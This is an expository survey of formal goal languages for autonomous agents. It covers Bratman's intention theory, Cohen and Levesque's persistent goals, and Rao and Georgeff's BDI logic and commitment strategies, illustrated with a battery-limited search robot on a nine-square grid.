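# Formal Specification of Goals for Autonomous Agents: Belief-Desire-Intention Models and Later Goal Languages

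## Agents, goals and the logic used to describe them

A formal goal specification states what an artificial agent should bring about, in a language where each expression has one exact meaning. The instruction "Find the survivor and look after your battery" is not a formal specification, because it leaves unclear whether a robot may let its battery run out once it has found the survivor. Formal goal languages draw on the philosophy of action, the logic of time and programming language design, which researchers on multi-agent systems have been combining since the 1980s. The best-known result is the family of belief-desire-intention (BDI) models, which separately represent what an agent takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has committed itself to.

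In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions over time. *Intelligent Agents*, an early survey by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), helped to fix the vocabulary. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, lists the properties that researchers usually expect of an agent: autonomy (acting without direct human control), reactivity (responding in time to changes around it), proactivity (taking the initiative in pursuit of its goals) and social ability (dealing with other agents). Even a thermostat links sensing to action, so one can ask whether it wants the room to be warm. Botti recalls Daniel Dennett's 1971 answer that talk of beliefs and desires is justified wherever it helps to explain and predict what a system does, and this justification is enough for BDI research.

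### The search robot

Picture a robot in a collapsed building. The floor is a grid of nine squares, and a trapped person lies on one of them.

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

The set-up simplifies a rescue scenario in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), where a robot likewise detects a human only by entering the same square. The robot also has a battery. It starts with eight units of charge on square 1, which holds the charger. Moving to a neighbouring square (never diagonally) uses one unit, standing still uses none, and entering square 1 refills the battery at once. The robot must find the person, and it must never let the battery run flat (reach zero).

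These two demands can conflict. Sweeping the grid in the order 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7, 8, 9 covers every square in eight moves, but the charge reaches zero on square 9. A loop around the edge also takes eight moves and is safe because it ends at the charger, but it misses square 5, which then needs a separate trip.

A declarative goal, such as "the person has been found", describes a state of affairs to bring about or keep, while a procedural goal, such as "sweep the grid row by row", names a task to carry out.

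### Why store a goal at all?

A programmer could give the robot the edge loop and the second trip without storing the goal itself. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, grant that an agent may consist only of plans. But if a plan fails for an unforeseen reason, such as rubble blocking the way from 6 to 9, a robot that holds only the route has no record of the route's purpose and so no basis for choosing another. A robot that stores the goal can look for a different plan. It can also adopt a new goal at its owner's request, suspend one while it deals with something more urgent, and drop one that it has reached or that has become impossible.

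Making a goal and its limits explicit helps an agent decide when to stop. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) give the example of an agent that books flights. With an explicit goal and limits, it can search every connection within a sensible corridor and then give up, instead of booking a trip from Amsterdam to Paris by way of Rome. They contrast this with agents built on large language models, whose goals an observer typically has to infer from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs by Bellot and colleagues that gaps between an agent's internal model of the world and the real environment limit what an observer can infer about its goals.

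The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) concludes that learned intentions remain mostly implicit and opaque, although it describes some hybrid systems that write their intentions in plain text. People can read this text, but it has no fixed meaning that a proof could use.

### Bratman's theory of intention

The "I" in BDI, which stands for intention, comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Earlier theories tended to explain action by belief and desire alone. For example, someone raises an arm because they want a cab and believe that raising it will get one. Bratman instead studied intentions about the future, and asked why people form them when they could decide everything on the spot.

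In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a short 1992 restatement of his view, Bratman gives two reasons for settling some matters early. Deliberation takes time, and there is often too little time at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Intentions meet both needs as parts of larger plans, which are partial. In his example, he has decided to take a flight home on Sunday evening but has not yet decided how to reach the airport. He must decide that in time or the plan will fail. Plans are hierarchical in that an intention about an end comes to contain intentions about the means.

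An agent must work out how to fill the gaps in its plan, and the plan also restricts the possible solutions. The afternoon limousine would get Bratman to the airport, but he has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon, so he compares only the cab and the bus. Prior intentions thus filter new options, and the agent spends its limited thinking time on the few that remain.

None of this would work if agents dropped their intentions whenever something changed. Donald Davidson had likened an intention to an interim report, a judgement on present evidence with no special claim to survive new evidence. Bratman thinks this overlooks the effort of reconsidering, since an agent makes other plans that depend on the intention and would have to reopen some of them too. So it can be reasonable to keep an intention even when a full review would have changed the agent's mind, provided that the improvement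 would have been worth less than the effort of the review. An agent cannot make this comparison every time, because doing so would itself be deliberation. Bratman therefore judges an agent's habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering by how well they serve it in the long run. However, an agent that comes to believe it cannot do what it intends must always reconsider.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a machine. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override lists the conditions under which a conflicting option is considered anyway. In one example, a robot named Rosie brings a replacement picture tube to repair a computer display and finds that somebody has only turned the contrast down, so reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. In another, the old tube turns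 out to be repairable, but Rosie spends so long comparing repair with replacement that fitting the new tube would have been better. The designer cannot remove both kinds of error, because an override that triggers less often reduces wasted deliberation but misses more opportunities.

The 1988 paper left open what the override should contain, and the matter is still unsettled. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, finds that the detailed proposals since then are either tied to one task or require too much computation, when the override has to take less computation than the deliberation it is there to avoid. He suggests that the agent reconsider when an incompatible option looks valuable enough on some single dimension, one it can assess with almost no computation. He also reports the point that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation takes very little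 computation. This applies to the nine-square robot, whose world is so small that it could plan afresh after every move.

Some philosophers object that intentions are just certain combinations of belief and desire. Cariani replies that this matters little to a designer, who has reason enough to store intentions separately if they play a different role from desires inside the machine.

In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarize Bratman's view that an agent gives up an intention when it has achieved it, believes it impossible to achieve, or has abandoned a further intention that this one served. They call the theory semi-formal because Bratman identified the concepts and related them to one another but did not define them mathematically. The logicians who formalized the theory either defined intention in terms of persistence or gave it its own operator. Both approaches required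 formal accounts of belief and time.

### Possible worlds

Suppose the robot has searched squares 1 to 6 without finding the person and now stands on square 4. As far as it can tell, the person is on square 7, 8 or 9. A logician models this with three possible worlds, w7, w8 and w9, one for each square, and says that the robot *believes* a statement if the statement is true in every world the robot has not ruled out.

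So the robot believes that the person is in the bottom row, because this is true in all three worlds. It does not believe that the person is on 9, because this is false in w7 and w8. Nor does it believe that the person is *not* on 9, because this is false in w9. The definition distinguishes "does not believe p" from "believes not-p", a difference that is easy to miss with a simple list of facts.

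For each world w, B(w) is the set of worlds compatible with what the agent believes at w. The standard logic of belief, as Meyer and colleagues set it out, puts three conditions on these sets. The first is that B(w) must contain at least one world, which rules out believing both p and not-p. The other two ensure that if the agent believes p, it believes that it does, and if it does not believe p, it believes that it does not. The real world need not be in the set, so the agent can have false beliefs. For example, a faulty sensor might lead the robot to rule out square 9 when the person is there.

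A known limitation of the model is that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however remote, because whatever follows from those beliefs is also true in all of its belief worlds. No program with limited time derives all of these consequences, so the sets of belief worlds are better read as an idealisation of the information an agent has than as a description of its memory.

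Goals can be represented by a second set of worlds, those in which things go as the agent prefers. The formal theories differ on how the two sets should relate.

### Time: one trace, or a tree of futures

A goal concerns what happens later, so the logic must be able to talk about sequences. A trace is one possible history of a system, state by state. Here is one that continues from square 4, with the person on square 9:

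| State | Robot's square | Charge | Person found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 4 | 3 | no |
| s1 | 1 | 8 | no |
| s2 | 4 | 7 | no |
| s3 | 7 | 6 | no |
| s4 | 8 | 5 | no |
| s5 | 9 | 4 | yes |

After s5 the robot stands still, and the same state repeats for ever. Linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a single trace, has four operators that matter here:

- **Next**, `X p`: p holds in the following state. `X charger` is true at s0, because at s1 the robot is on the charger.
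- **Eventually**, `F p`: p holds now or in some later state. `F found` is true at s0, thanks to s5.
- **Always**, `G p`: p holds now and in every later state. `G ¬flat` ("always not flat") is true at s0, since the charge never reaches zero.
- **Until**, `p U q`: q holds now or at some later state, and p holds in every state before that. `¬bottom U charger` is true at s0: the robot stays out of the bottom row until it has reached the charger.

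If the robot instead continues from square 4 without recharging, it passes through squares 7 and 8 and reaches the person on square 9 with no charge left. On this second trace, `F found` is still true, but `G ¬flat` is false. The "until" formula is also false, because the robot enters the bottom row without first reaching the charger. A third robot stays on square 4 forever, so it never enters the bottom row or reaches the charger. The strong "until" defined above is false for this robot because it requires the second condition to come true. Weak "until" allows the first condition to hold forever, so the idle robot satisfies it. Confusing the two can easily produce a goal that an agent can meet by doing nothing.

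Temporal logic began in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999, revised 2024) traces it to the 1950s and Arthur Prior, whose interests included free will and divine foreknowledge. Hans Kamp added "until" in 1968, and Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for computer programs in 1977. Computer scientists usually define "eventually" to include the present moment, as above, while philosophers often exclude it.

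A single trace leaves out an important fact about an agent, that it could have acted otherwise. From square 4 with three units of charge, the robot can go back to the charger or press on. Its possible histories form a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli, in *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, introduced paired operators for properties that hold along one path and along all paths. From square 4, *some* path leads the robot to the person without its battery ever going flat, but not *all* paths keep the battery charged. The later logic CTL* lets a formula combine "on some path" and "on all paths" freely with the four operators, and one of the main BDI logics builds on it.

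### Checking a system, and the difference between a goal and a specification

Once the requirement is a formula, a program called a model checker can test a design against it by examining every reachable state of the system. If the formula does not hold, the model checker can return a trace that violates it. For example, a robot might sweep the grid in the order 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7, 8, 9 and stop when it finds the person. If the person is on any of the first eight squares, the robot stops before its battery runs out, so testing only those cases would reveal no fault. A model checker also tries the ninth square and reports the trace in which the battery runs out.

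The drawback of this method is that each added detail multiplies the number of states. Nine squares for the robot, nine for the person and nine levels of charge give 729 combinations. If the robot also remembers which squares it has searched, each combination has 512 possible memories, and the total rises to 373,248, although many of these states can never occur. Even so, researchers have used the method to check the BDI agent that controls a pilotless aircraft, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes.

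In the sweeping robot's case, the model checker is given `G ¬flat`, but the robot doesn't store it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would call the formula a specification here. They define a goal as "a mental attitude representing preferred progressions of a particular multi-agent system" which the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. Progressions are roughly traces, so the same formula can express either a specification or a goal. It is a specification when somebody else compares the robot's behaviour against it, and it becomes a goal when the robot stores it and uses it to decide what to do, for instance by turning back at square 4.

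A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies `G ¬flat` without having any goals, and a robot that has the goal of keeping its battery charged may still go flat if the battery leaks. The definition also seems to exclude suspended goals, since an agent makes no effort towards a goal it has put on hold. The paper still counts these as goals because the agent will resume them as soon as that is possible and useful.

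## Intention defined as a persistent goal

Bratman had argued that intention is a distinct attitude that cannot be reduced to belief and desire. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which followed a first version in 1987, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned his theory into a logic but defined intention in terms of other concepts. The logic's basic terms are belief, preference, time and action, and an intention is, roughly, a preference for some future state that the agent keeps until it thinks the matter is settled. Meyer and colleagues call this reduction surprising, given Bratman's argument. It keeps the logic simpler, since every basic operator adds complications, as Creel (2005) points out in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. It also means that the properties of intentions must follow from the definition, so researchers can try to prove them or find counterexamples,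 which make up much of the later literature.

### Belief implies preference

A possible world in this logic is one complete sequence of events. Time does not branch within a world, so an agent that is unsure about the future is unsure which world it is in.

The agent selects the histories it prefers from those it thinks possible. If B(w) is the set of belief worlds at w, and P(w) is the set of preferred worlds, then P(w) ⊆ B(w). Cohen and Levesque call this condition realism, because it stops an agent from choosing a future it believes cannot happen. The agent prefers p, written `Pref p`, if p is true in every world in P(w).

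The condition has a strange consequence. If the agent believes p, then p is true throughout B(w), and therefore throughout the smaller set P(w), so the agent also prefers p:

`Bel p → Pref p`

A robot that believes its left wheel has jammed thereby "prefers" a jammed wheel. The operator makes more sense when read as picking out what holds in all the futures the agent has chosen, rather than what the agent likes. Those futures include whatever the agent regards as fixed. The robot can still prefer that the wheel turn freely later, provided it believes this happens in some possible history.

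### Three definitions

Meyer and colleagues simplify the 1990 definitions to three lines. For a single agent, and with the original escape condition q put back, they are:

```
AGoal p   =  Pref F p  ∧  Bel ¬p
PGoal p   =  AGoal p  ∧  (AGoal p) W (Bel p ∨ Bel G ¬p ∨ q)
Intend p  =  PGoal p  ∧  Bel F ∃a Happ(a, p)
```

An agent has an *achievement goal* that p if it prefers that p be true at some time and believes that p is false now. It has a *persistent goal* if it keeps this achievement goal until it believes that p is true, it believes that p will never be true, or a condition q holds (`W` is weak "until"). An *intention* is a persistent goal that the agent believes some action of its own will fulfil, where `Happ(a, p)` means that the agent performs action a next and p holds right afterwards.

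The condition q covers cases where the agent no longer has a reason to pursue the goal. Meyer and colleagues describe a student who comes back to the dormitory at night without a key and plans to climb the wall, when another student happens to open the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but no longer needs to. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, report that Cohen and Levesque call commitment "fanatical" without such a condition and "relativized" with one. The condition may also concern somebody else's intentions, which gave Cohen and Levesque a preliminary account of commitments between people. But the modeller chooses q, and if q is always true, the agent can drop the goal at any time and still count as committed. Meyer and colleagues leave q out of their own version because it is hard to prove anything general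 with it.

Now take p to be `found`, and let the robot follow the trace in which it goes back from square 4 to recharge and then searches the bottom row. At s0 the robot believes it has not found the person, and it eventually finds the person in every history it prefers, so it has the achievement goal. Driving to the charger at s1 takes it further from the bottom row but does not release it from the goal. At s3 and s4 it finds squares 7 and 8 empty. It now believes the person is on square 9, but it has not yet found them and must keep the goal. It may first drop the goal at s5, when it enters square 9 and detects the person.

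Suppose instead that rubble blocks the way from 8 to 9. This does not release the robot from its goal, because it can go round through 5 and 6. If it finds the way from 6 blocked too, it comes to believe that it will never find the person and may give up. If q is "the operator has recalled the robot", a recall releases the robot at any point.

Whether the robot has a persistent goal at s0 depends partly on what happens later. If a fault erases the goal from its memory at s2, the robot did not have a persistent goal at s0, even though its state at s0 was the same as it would have been without the fault. Creel notes that an agent can therefore be wrong about its own commitments.

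Where each world has only one future, the last definition requires the agent to believe that it *will* achieve p by an action, which is stronger than Meyer and colleagues' gloss that the agent believes it *can*. A robot that thinks rubble may have sealed off square 9 can have the persistent goal of finding the person, but on this definition it does not intend to. The 1990 definition puts the belief inside the goal. The agent is committed to having brought p about by some course of action, just after believing that it was about to do so. This excludes accidental success, such as when a robot skids into square 9.

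### A goal kept for ever

Meyer and colleagues write the second definition with the usual symbol for "until", but the original uses "before", meaning that if the agent ever drops the goal, one of the release conditions must have come true by then. The lecture slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009) define "p before q" as `¬(¬p U q)`, which is true if q never happens. The "until" is therefore weak, and a robot that searches forever satisfies the definition.

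Cohen and Levesque rule out endless pursuit with a separate assumption that an agent eventually drops every goal. Munindar Singh showed in 1992 that this has an absurd result. In his example, which Creel retells, Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that this is impossible, and he never has a false belief about whether Kohl is there. By the assumption, he will eventually drop the goal. He may do so only after believing that Kohl is on the summit or that Kohl never will be, and the example rules out the second belief. So at some point Singh believes that Kohl is on the summit, and since his beliefs on the matter are true, Kohl is there, even if neither man has done anything to bring it about.

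The assumption is at fault because it limits how long an agent keeps a goal but does not require the agent to act. In a later paper, also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger add a rule against procrastination, which requires the agent to form an intention backed by a plan at some time, unless it comes to believe the goal impossible before dropping it.

Singh also found that Cohen and Levesque's definition prevents an agent from intending the same action twice in a row. They treat an intention to do something as a persistent goal of having just done it, and a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that its object is currently false. The robot has to move right from square 7 to 8 and then from 8 to 9, but on square 8 it knows that it has just moved right, so it cannot intend to move right. Creel and colleagues answer by tying each action to an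 expected result. The robot intends its second move to put it on square 9, where it is not yet, just as a lumberjack intends each stroke to cut deeper than the last.

### The side-effect problem

A logic of intention should not contain the law that an agent who intends p, and believes that p brings about q, also intends q. A patient can intend to have a tooth pulled and believe that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. On Bratman's account, an agent looks for ways to achieve what it intends and rejects options that conflict with it, so a patient who intended pain would have to turn down an anaesthetic. Rao and Georgeff credit the example to Cohen and Levesque's 1987 paper.

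Let `pulled` mean that the tooth has just come out. The patient is not in pain now, and she believes `G (pulled → pain)`. Preference alone does not prevent pain from being one of her goals. In every history she prefers, the tooth comes out at some moment. These histories are all among her belief worlds, so that moment is painful in each of them, and she therefore prefers `F pain`. Because she also believes that she is not in pain now, she has the achievement goal of being in pain.

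Suppose the dentist offers the patient an injection, and she stops believing that the extraction must hurt. Some of her preferred histories are now painless, so pain is no longer her goal. She has dropped the goal without coming to believe either that she is in pain or that she will never be in pain again, the only two permitted reasons for dropping a persistent goal. The goal was therefore never persistent, and because intention requires a persistent goal, she never intended the pain. This case shows that the unwanted law does not hold in general.

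But this patient changed her mind about the connection. Rao and Georgeff object that the solution depends on such a change, and that the problem remains for an agent who always believes that the side effect will occur. Creel, however, lists among the logic's features that persistent goals do not carry over to side effects even for such an agent.

The definitions partly support each view. Imagined as a case, a patient never doubts that having her tooth extracted will involve pain, always knows whether she is in pain, and goes through with the extraction. Until the tooth comes out, she prefers that it come out, and therefore prefers that there be pain. She may drop the goal of pain once she believes she is in pain, which happens no later than when the tooth comes out. The goal therefore lasts exactly as long as a persistent goal must. Since she also believes that something she does will bring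 about the extraction and the pain with it, she intends the pain under the simplified definition.

Suppose instead that the same patient comes to believe that the tooth can never be pulled, and that she is unsure whether anything else will ever cause her pain. She drops the goal of having it pulled, and if her preferred histories now include one without any pain, she drops the goal of pain too. She believes neither that she is in pain nor that she never will be, so that goal was not persistent, and Creel is right that there is no general law. (A patient who already has toothache is an exception for a more trivial reason, since nobody can have an achievement goal of something they believe is already true.) But these exceptions don't help much. On Monday, whether the patient intends pain depends on whether she will give up on the extraction on Tuesday, and in the ordinary case, where all goes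 to plan, Rao and Georgeff's objection stands.

Their own solution makes intention a separate operator. Meyer and colleagues mention another solution, by Su and colleagues, that replaces the sets of preferred worlds with a different kind of structure. The drawback is that an agent can prefer "p and q" without preferring both p and q individually.

### Repairs and the objections behind them

Sadek, one of the few researchers to build directly on the theory, objected to the principle that belief implies preference. He required only that the preferred worlds and the belief worlds overlap. An agent still cannot believe p while preferring not-p, but it need not prefer everything it believes. The robot, for example, no longer has to prefer its jammed wheel. The change also weakens the first step of the side-effect argument, because some preferred worlds may now lie outside the belief worlds and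 include the extraction without the pain. However, the agent is then partly guided by futures it believes cannot occur.

Herzig and Longin, in *C&L intention revisited*, changed the definition of an achievement goal:

`AGoal p  =  Pref F Bel p  ∧  ¬Bel p`

Under the new definition, the agent aims to *believe* that p is true. The argument for this change is that an agent should eventually be able to drop an intention, which it can do only once it believes it has succeeded. The example given is a general who sends a message and is sure of never learning whether it arrived. Cohen and Levesque's definition lets the general have the goal that the message arrive, even though the general could never drop it as achieved, but the new definition rules this goal out. That seems too strict, since someone who makes a will can want the money to reach the heirs without expecting to learn whether it does.

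The second half of the formula is easier to accept. A robot whose camera shows a blurred shape on square 9 may believe neither that it has found the person nor that it has not. Under the 1990 definition, it then has no achievement goal, because it lacks the belief `¬found`. Under Herzig and Longin's definition, it keeps the goal until it is sure it has found the person.

Sadek and Bretier turned to the link between the goal and the agent's own action. In Cohen and Levesque's definition p has to hold right after something the agent does, which leaves out cooperation. A robot that finds a slab in its way may radio a crew to lift it, and the crew's action is then the one that clears the path. Sadek and Bretier therefore require only that the agent prefer to do something after which p *eventually* holds:

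`Intend p  =  PGoal p  ∧  Pref F ∃a Happ(a, F p)`

Herzig and Longin also considered a stronger version, in which the agent wants to perform every action that it believes would lead to its goal. They rejected it because someone who intends to go to Paris would then be committed to stealing a car if the trains were on strike.

None of these formulas requires the action to cause the result. Herzig and Lorini point out that under Cohen and Levesque's definition, a person could intend it to be sunny merely because they have breakfast just before sunrise. Sadek and Bretier's version is worse, since anything done earlier in the night would also count. Herzig and Lorini add the condition that the agent believes the others, nature included, will not bring p about without the agent. This excludes the sunrise case, and it also means that a robot cannot intend to find the person itself if it expects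 a human crew to find them anyway.

*A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig, 2008) distinguishes trying to act from succeeding, since an intention leads only to an attempt. Its central principle is that an agent that attempts a feasible action performs it.

Persistence may not need to be part of the definition. Herzig and Lorini assume that an agent does not forget its preferences after an event it had allowed for. This lets them prove that after such an event the agent either believes it has reached its goal or still has the goal. Only an event that its preferred futures had excluded can make it revise its goals. The definition therefore no longer needs the unspecified condition q.

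### Desires, upkeep and plans

The logic largely leaves out desire. Preference, as Cohen and Levesque use it, is what remains after beliefs have filtered the agent's desires, and the theory does not describe how the agent chose among those desires. The robot's second demand also does not fit the definition of an achievement goal, because the robot knows the battery is not flat. Herzig and Lorini define a separate intention to *maintain* p, which an agent has if it believes p and intends that p always be true.

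Meyer and colleagues think Cohen and Levesque's logic leaves out the central part of Bratman's theory, the refinement of plans. A person might intend to visit Paris next month, later decide to go by train, and later still decide to take a taxi to the station. Bratman treats these as stages in filling out one plan, but Cohen and Levesque's logic treats them as separate intentions, and no formula marks the taxi as a means to the train or the train as a means to Paris. If the trip falls through, the intention to take a taxi should lapse too, but it does so only if the modeller has written the right escape condition into that intention.

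## Belief, goal and intention as separate operators over branching time

Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of belief, preference and time. In 1991, Rao and Georgeff published a rival logic that gives intention a separate operator, alongside those for belief and goal. The definition of intention no longer determines how long an agent keeps one, so the modeller chooses a separate axiom for that. The logic also lets time branch inside each possible world. Most of its strengths and some of its oddities come from this change.

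### A tree inside each world

A world in Cohen and Levesque's logic is a single history. Rao and Georgeff's worlds are trees, each with one past and many possible futures. Two operators, equivalent to the path quantifiers of CTL*, describe the futures that start from the present moment:

- `optional ψ`: ψ holds on at least one path.
- `inevitable ψ`: ψ holds on every path.

The trees separate what an agent does not know from what it has not yet decided. Rao and Georgeff compare these trees with a decision tree, in which some forks stand for chance and others for the decision-maker's choices. Each outcome of a chance fork becomes a separate world, and the choices become branches within each world.

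The search robot is again on square 4, with three units of charge and squares 7, 8 and 9 still to search. Each of its three belief worlds, b7, b8 and b9, now contains everything the robot could do from here. `optional F found` is true in all three, because each contains a route to the person. `inevitable F found` is false in all three, because the robot could stay on square 4 for ever. The robot therefore believes that it can find the person, but does not believe that it will.

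Each step in a tree is an event that either succeeds or fails. A thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries leave the world in three different states, so the logic has to distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. `does(e)` means that the agent attempts e at the next step, whatever the result. One of the axioms is `INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)`. It covers only an intention to act at the very next step, so an agent with the intention `inevitable F does(e)`, to do e at some time, is free to wait. This answers the objection by Meyer and colleagues that the axiom is too strict because an agent may want to postpone what it intends.

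`BEL`, `GOAL` and `INTEND` each have their own set of worlds, which can change from moment to moment. For example, the agent intends p at a given moment if p is true in all its intention worlds at that moment. Desires may conflict, but goals are desires the agent has chosen to pursue, so they must be consistent with one another.

### Strong realism

A *sub-world* is a world with some branches removed from its tree and nothing else changed. Rao and Georgeff's *strong realism* condition requires every belief world to have at least one goal world among its sub-worlds. A matching condition requires every goal world to have at least one intention world among its sub-worlds.

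In b9, the person is on square 9. Let the goal world g9 keep only the branches on which the robot finds the person within ten steps and never runs flat, and let the intention world i9 keep only those on which it also heads for the charger at once. Here is what happens to four of the branches:

| What the robot does from square 4 | b9 | g9 | i9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays there for ever | kept | cut | cut |
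| Goes straight to 9 and runs flat | kept | cut | cut |
| Waits one step, recharges, then goes to 9 | kept | kept | cut |
| Recharges at once, then goes to 9 | kept | kept | kept |

Now suppose the robot has the goal `optional F found`, and pick any of its belief worlds. By strong realism, one of that world's sub-worlds is a goal world, and some path in the goal world leads to the person. The belief world contains the same path with the same facts along it, so `optional F found` is true there as well. This works for every belief world, so the robot believes `optional F found`. The argument applies to any formula α that stays true when the missing branches are put back:

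`GOAL(α) → BEL(α)`

Rao and Georgeff call these O-formulas. Roughly, they are the formulas with no claims of inevitability outside a belief, goal or intention. The same reasoning gives `INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)`.

The law does not hold for `inevitable`. In g9 the robot inevitably finds the person, because the branches where it fails are gone. b9 still has those branches, so the robot can have the goal `inevitable F found` while believing only that success is possible. Singh, Rao and Georgeff (1999), in *Formal Methods in DAI*, describe someone who wants to win the lottery and intends to buy a ticket, but does not believe they will win. Strong realism permits this as long as the person believes they could win.

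In Cohen and Levesque's logic, belief implies preference, which looks like the opposite law. Meyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two logics because they treat time differently, so "goal" seems to mean something different in each. In practice, a goal not yet achieved needs an `F`. The bare fact `found` is also an O-formula, so a robot with `GOAL(found)` already believes that it has found the person.

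Strong realism is a demanding condition for a rescuer. A robot that thinks rubble *may* have sealed off square 9 has a belief world in which no path leads to the person. It therefore does not believe `optional F found` and cannot have the goal of finding the person, although a human crew with the same doubt would surely keep searching. The modeller would have to give the robot a weaker goal, such as having searched every square it can reach. Rao and Georgeff present strong realism as one option, and they define a different relation between beliefs and goals in a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991).

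### Unwanted side effects

Suppose the robot believes that it cannot reach the person without scratching its casing, written `BEL(inevitable G (found → scratched))`. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, all preferred worlds come from the belief worlds, so scratches would become a goal, as pain did for the dental patient.

Strong realism requires every belief world to have a corresponding goal world, but not every goal world to have a corresponding belief world. So besides g7, g8 and g9, the robot may also have a fourth goal world, in which it finds the person and stays unscratched. Finding the person is a goal because `inevitable F found` is true in all four goal worlds, but being scratched is not, because `inevitable F scratched` is false in the fourth. Being scratched is not an intention either, because the fourth goal world must have an intention world among its sub-worlds, and a sub-world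 only removes branches, so the robot stays unscratched there too.

This works even when the robot holds its belief firmly, a case that Rao and Georgeff thought Cohen and Levesque could not handle. The agent can also still use the belief when planning. For instance, the patient at the dentist's can bring a strong painkiller because she expects pain.

The fourth world is hard to interpret, though. The robot believes that nothing like it can happen, and an unscratched rescue is not one of its goals, since it does not occur in g7, g8 or g9. The logic allows such a world but does not require it, and a robot without one has scratches as a goal. So Rao and Georgeff have proved that an agent *can* avoid adopting side effects, but the logic does not explain what makes something a side effect rather than an end.

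Goals do remain closed under implications that are themselves goals:

`GOAL(p) ∧ GOAL(p → q) → GOAL(q)`

The same holds for intentions. If the robot has the goals of finding the person and of sending a report whenever it finds someone, then it also has the goal of sending a report, as it should. But every logical truth also becomes a goal and an intention of every agent, which is less desirable. For example, the robot intends that it will either find the person or not. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this as a general problem of possible-worlds logics and suggest a weaker semantics that would partly solve it.

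### Three commitment strategies

So far nothing prevents the robot from intending to find the person now and forgetting about it a moment later. Singh, Rao and Georgeff report general agreement that commitment belongs in the rules for revising intentions and not in the meaning of intention, though two of the three had argued for that view themselves. The 1991 paper offers three such rules. Write `I` for `INTEND(inevitable F p)`, the intention that p come true eventually whatever happens. With `W` for weak "until", the axioms are:

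```
Blind           I → inevitable ( I W  BEL p )
Single-minded   I → inevitable ( I W (BEL p ∨ ¬BEL(optional F p)) )
Open-minded     I → inevitable ( I W (BEL p ∨ ¬GOAL(optional F p)) )
```

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention to achieve p until it believes that p is true. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention if it stops believing that p is still possible. An open-minded agent may drop it when it believes that p is true or when p is no longer among the possibilities it has as goals.

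Let p be `found`. The robot has searched every square except 9, and now it discovers that rubble blocks both ways in.

If the robot is **blindly committed**, it must keep its intention, because it does not believe it has found the person. Strong realism makes matters worse. An agent that intends p to come true inevitably also intends it to be possible, so it has that possibility as a goal and therefore believes in it:

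`INTEND(inevitable F found) → BEL(optional F found)`

As long as the robot has the intention, then, it must believe that there is a way to reach the person. Together, the two axioms rule out the discovery in the example, because a blindly committed robot cannot conclude that the person is out of reach, whatever its sensors detect.

A **single-minded** robot may give up once it no longer believes that it can reach the person. By the contrapositive of the same implication, it *must* give up at that point. Doubt is enough, because the robot need only stop believing that a route exists, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent had to believe that it would never succeed.

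An **open-minded** robot also gives up, since under strong realism it cannot have a goal that it does not believe is possible. It differs from a single-minded robot if the operator calls off the search while the person is still within reach. If the robot then no longer has the goal of finding the person, it may drop the intention if it is open-minded but must keep it if it is single-minded.

A designer can also combine strategies. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. It may change its goal, but as long as it wants to find the person, it does not keep reconsidering its route.

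### Why a blindly committed agent comes to believe it has succeeded

Rao and Georgeff add an axiom against endless deferral:

`INTEND(p) → inevitable F ¬INTEND(p)`

On every path, that is, there comes a time when the agent no longer has the intention. Together with blind commitment, this yields a surprisingly strong theorem:

1. Assume that the robot intends `inevitable F found`.
2. By the axiom of blind commitment, the robot keeps this intention on every path until it believes `found`. Because the "until" is weak, this leaves two kinds of path: those on which the robot comes to believe `found`, and those on which it keeps the intention for ever.
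3. The axiom against endless deferral rules out every path on which it keeps the intention for ever.
4. So on every path, the robot eventually believes that it has found the person.

`INTEND(inevitable F p) → inevitable F BEL p`

If the robot's beliefs are always true, it also follows that the robot actually finds the person. But Rao and Georgeff point out that the result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally, since the proof never uses the axiom that links intention to action. Under these axioms, even a robot that sits on its charger all day must come to believe that it has found the person. Singh's example of the German chancellor on Mount Everest exposed the same fault in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Singh, Rao and Georgeff later wrote that a major weakness of that theory is that persistence is sufficient for success, and the same criticism applies to this theorem.

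The versions for the other two strategies each need a further premise. A single-minded agent must keep believing that success is possible until it believes it has succeeded, and an open-minded agent must keep the possibility of success as a goal over the same period. Rao and Georgeff concede that an agent cannot guarantee either condition.

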